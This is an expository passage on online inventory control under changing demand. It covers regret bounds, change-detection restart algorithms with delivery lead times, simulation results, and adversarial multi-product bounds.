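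*Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{ST}$, either when customers wait or when they leave but orders arrive immediately. The rate has a simple explanation. After $n$ periods of a stretch, the error in estimated costs is about $1/\sqrt n$, and these errors add up to about $\sqrt{n}$. With $S$ stretches of length $T/S$, the sum is

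$$S\sqrt{T/S}=\sqrt{ST}.$$

The average loss per period is $\sqrt{S/T}$, so it depends on how long demand goes without changing. It approaches zero only if the number of changes grows more slowly than the horizon.

The paper's algorithms restart when they detect a change. The table gives their guarantees for a delivery time of $L$ periods, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column also omits the factor for delivery time.

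| What happens to unmet demand | Guaranteed regret | $T=10{,}000$, $S=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Customers wait | $(L+1)\sqrt{ST}$ | 316 |
| Lost, immediate delivery | $\sqrt{ST}$ | 316 |
| Lost, delayed delivery, $S$ known | $(L+1)^{2/3}S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 1,000 |
| Lost, delayed delivery, $S$ unknown | $(L+1)^{2/3}\min(ST^{2/3},\,S^{1/2}T^{3/4})$ | 3,162 |

When customers wait for out-of-stock items, the records include all demand, and the algorithm can calculate what any target would have cost. Lost sales alone don't worsen the rate, because occasional days at maximum stock supply the missing information. Lost sales combined with delayed delivery do worsen it, because those days then cost too much. Nobody has proved that the last two rates are the best possible.

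The paper also ran simulations over 10,000 periods, with a shortage costing 49 times as much as a spare unit. At each change, the program drew a new mean between 1 and 100. The figures below are for customers who wait and a two-period delivery time, and give regret as a percentage of the cost of always using the best target. The three methods eliminate bad targets in much the same way but restart at different times:

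| When the method restarts | No change | About 20 stretches | 100 stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a detected change | 6% | 200% | 218% |
| On a fixed schedule | 5% | 249% | 245% |
| Exactly at each change | 5% | 30% | 86% |

Detecting changes works better than following a schedule, and it adds almost no cost when demand is steady. But a regret of 200% means paying three times the best possible cost. Knowing the exact change dates would remove most of that regret, so the delay in detection is the largest expense. The thresholds the proofs require are cautious, and a CUSUM tuned to plausible shifts would probably find many of these changes sooner, but without the guarantee. The regret is also calculated from the long-run average cost of each target, so it leaves out the cost of stock still in transition after a change.

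The $\sqrt{ST}$ limit applies to the hardest demand distributions. Chen and colleagues prove that for stock that doesn't carry over, regret can grow only like $S\log(T/S)$, up to another logarithm, if the demand density stays above some minimum across the possible range. Small errors in the target then add very little cost. The shop's total extra cost during recovery also grows logarithmically, because estimating the new mean adds about $30/n$ to the daily cost after $n$ days, and the sum of these terms grows like $\log n$.

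For gradual change, the analysis uses $V$ instead of $S$, where $V$ is the sum of the differences between each period's demand distribution and the next. A controller that averages over $n$ periods has an error of about $1/\sqrt n$ from sampling noise and $nV/T$ from outdated data. Choosing $n$ to balance the two errors gives regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the best possible rate for general distributions.

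All these results assume that demand is random. Ichikawa, Takemura and Matsuoka (2026), in *Online Inventory Optimization in Non-Stationary Environment*, allow an opponent to choose it, for several products that share a warehouse. Their bound is

$$\sqrt{L_{\max}\,T\,(1+P_T)},$$

again up to logarithms. Here $P_T$ is the total distance that the comparison targets move, and $L_{\max}$ is the longest time any product needs to sell as many units as the warehouse can hold. If demand for a single product climbs steadily from zero to the warehouse's capacity, any fixed target loses an amount proportional to $T$. The bound for a target that follows demand grows more slowly, like $T^{3/4}$. In this case $P_T$ doesn't grow with $T$, but $L_{\max}$ grows like $\sqrt T$, because a longer climb means slower sales at the start. The factor $L_{\max}$ arises because a shop can raise its stock with one order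 but can lower it only by selling. A product that sells 2 units a day from a warehouse for 200 has a sell-out time of 100 days, compared with 10 for one that sells 20.

Their method keeps a hidden target that moves freely, and each period brings stock as close to it as the leftover units allow. *Optimal Hidden-Target Learning for Online Inventory Optimization on General Convex Sets* (Pineci and Xu, 2026) extends the guarantee to more general capacity limits. It shows that the gap between the hidden target and the actual stock behaves like a queue, growing when the target moves and shrinking as customers buy.

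The updates don't require full demand records. With the shop's costs, the hidden target rises by nine small steps after a period that sells out and falls by one after a period with stock left over. The rises and falls balance when one period in ten sells out, the right frequency when a shortage costs nine times as much as a spare unit. Neither paper allows for a delivery delay, so their guarantees don't apply to the shop.
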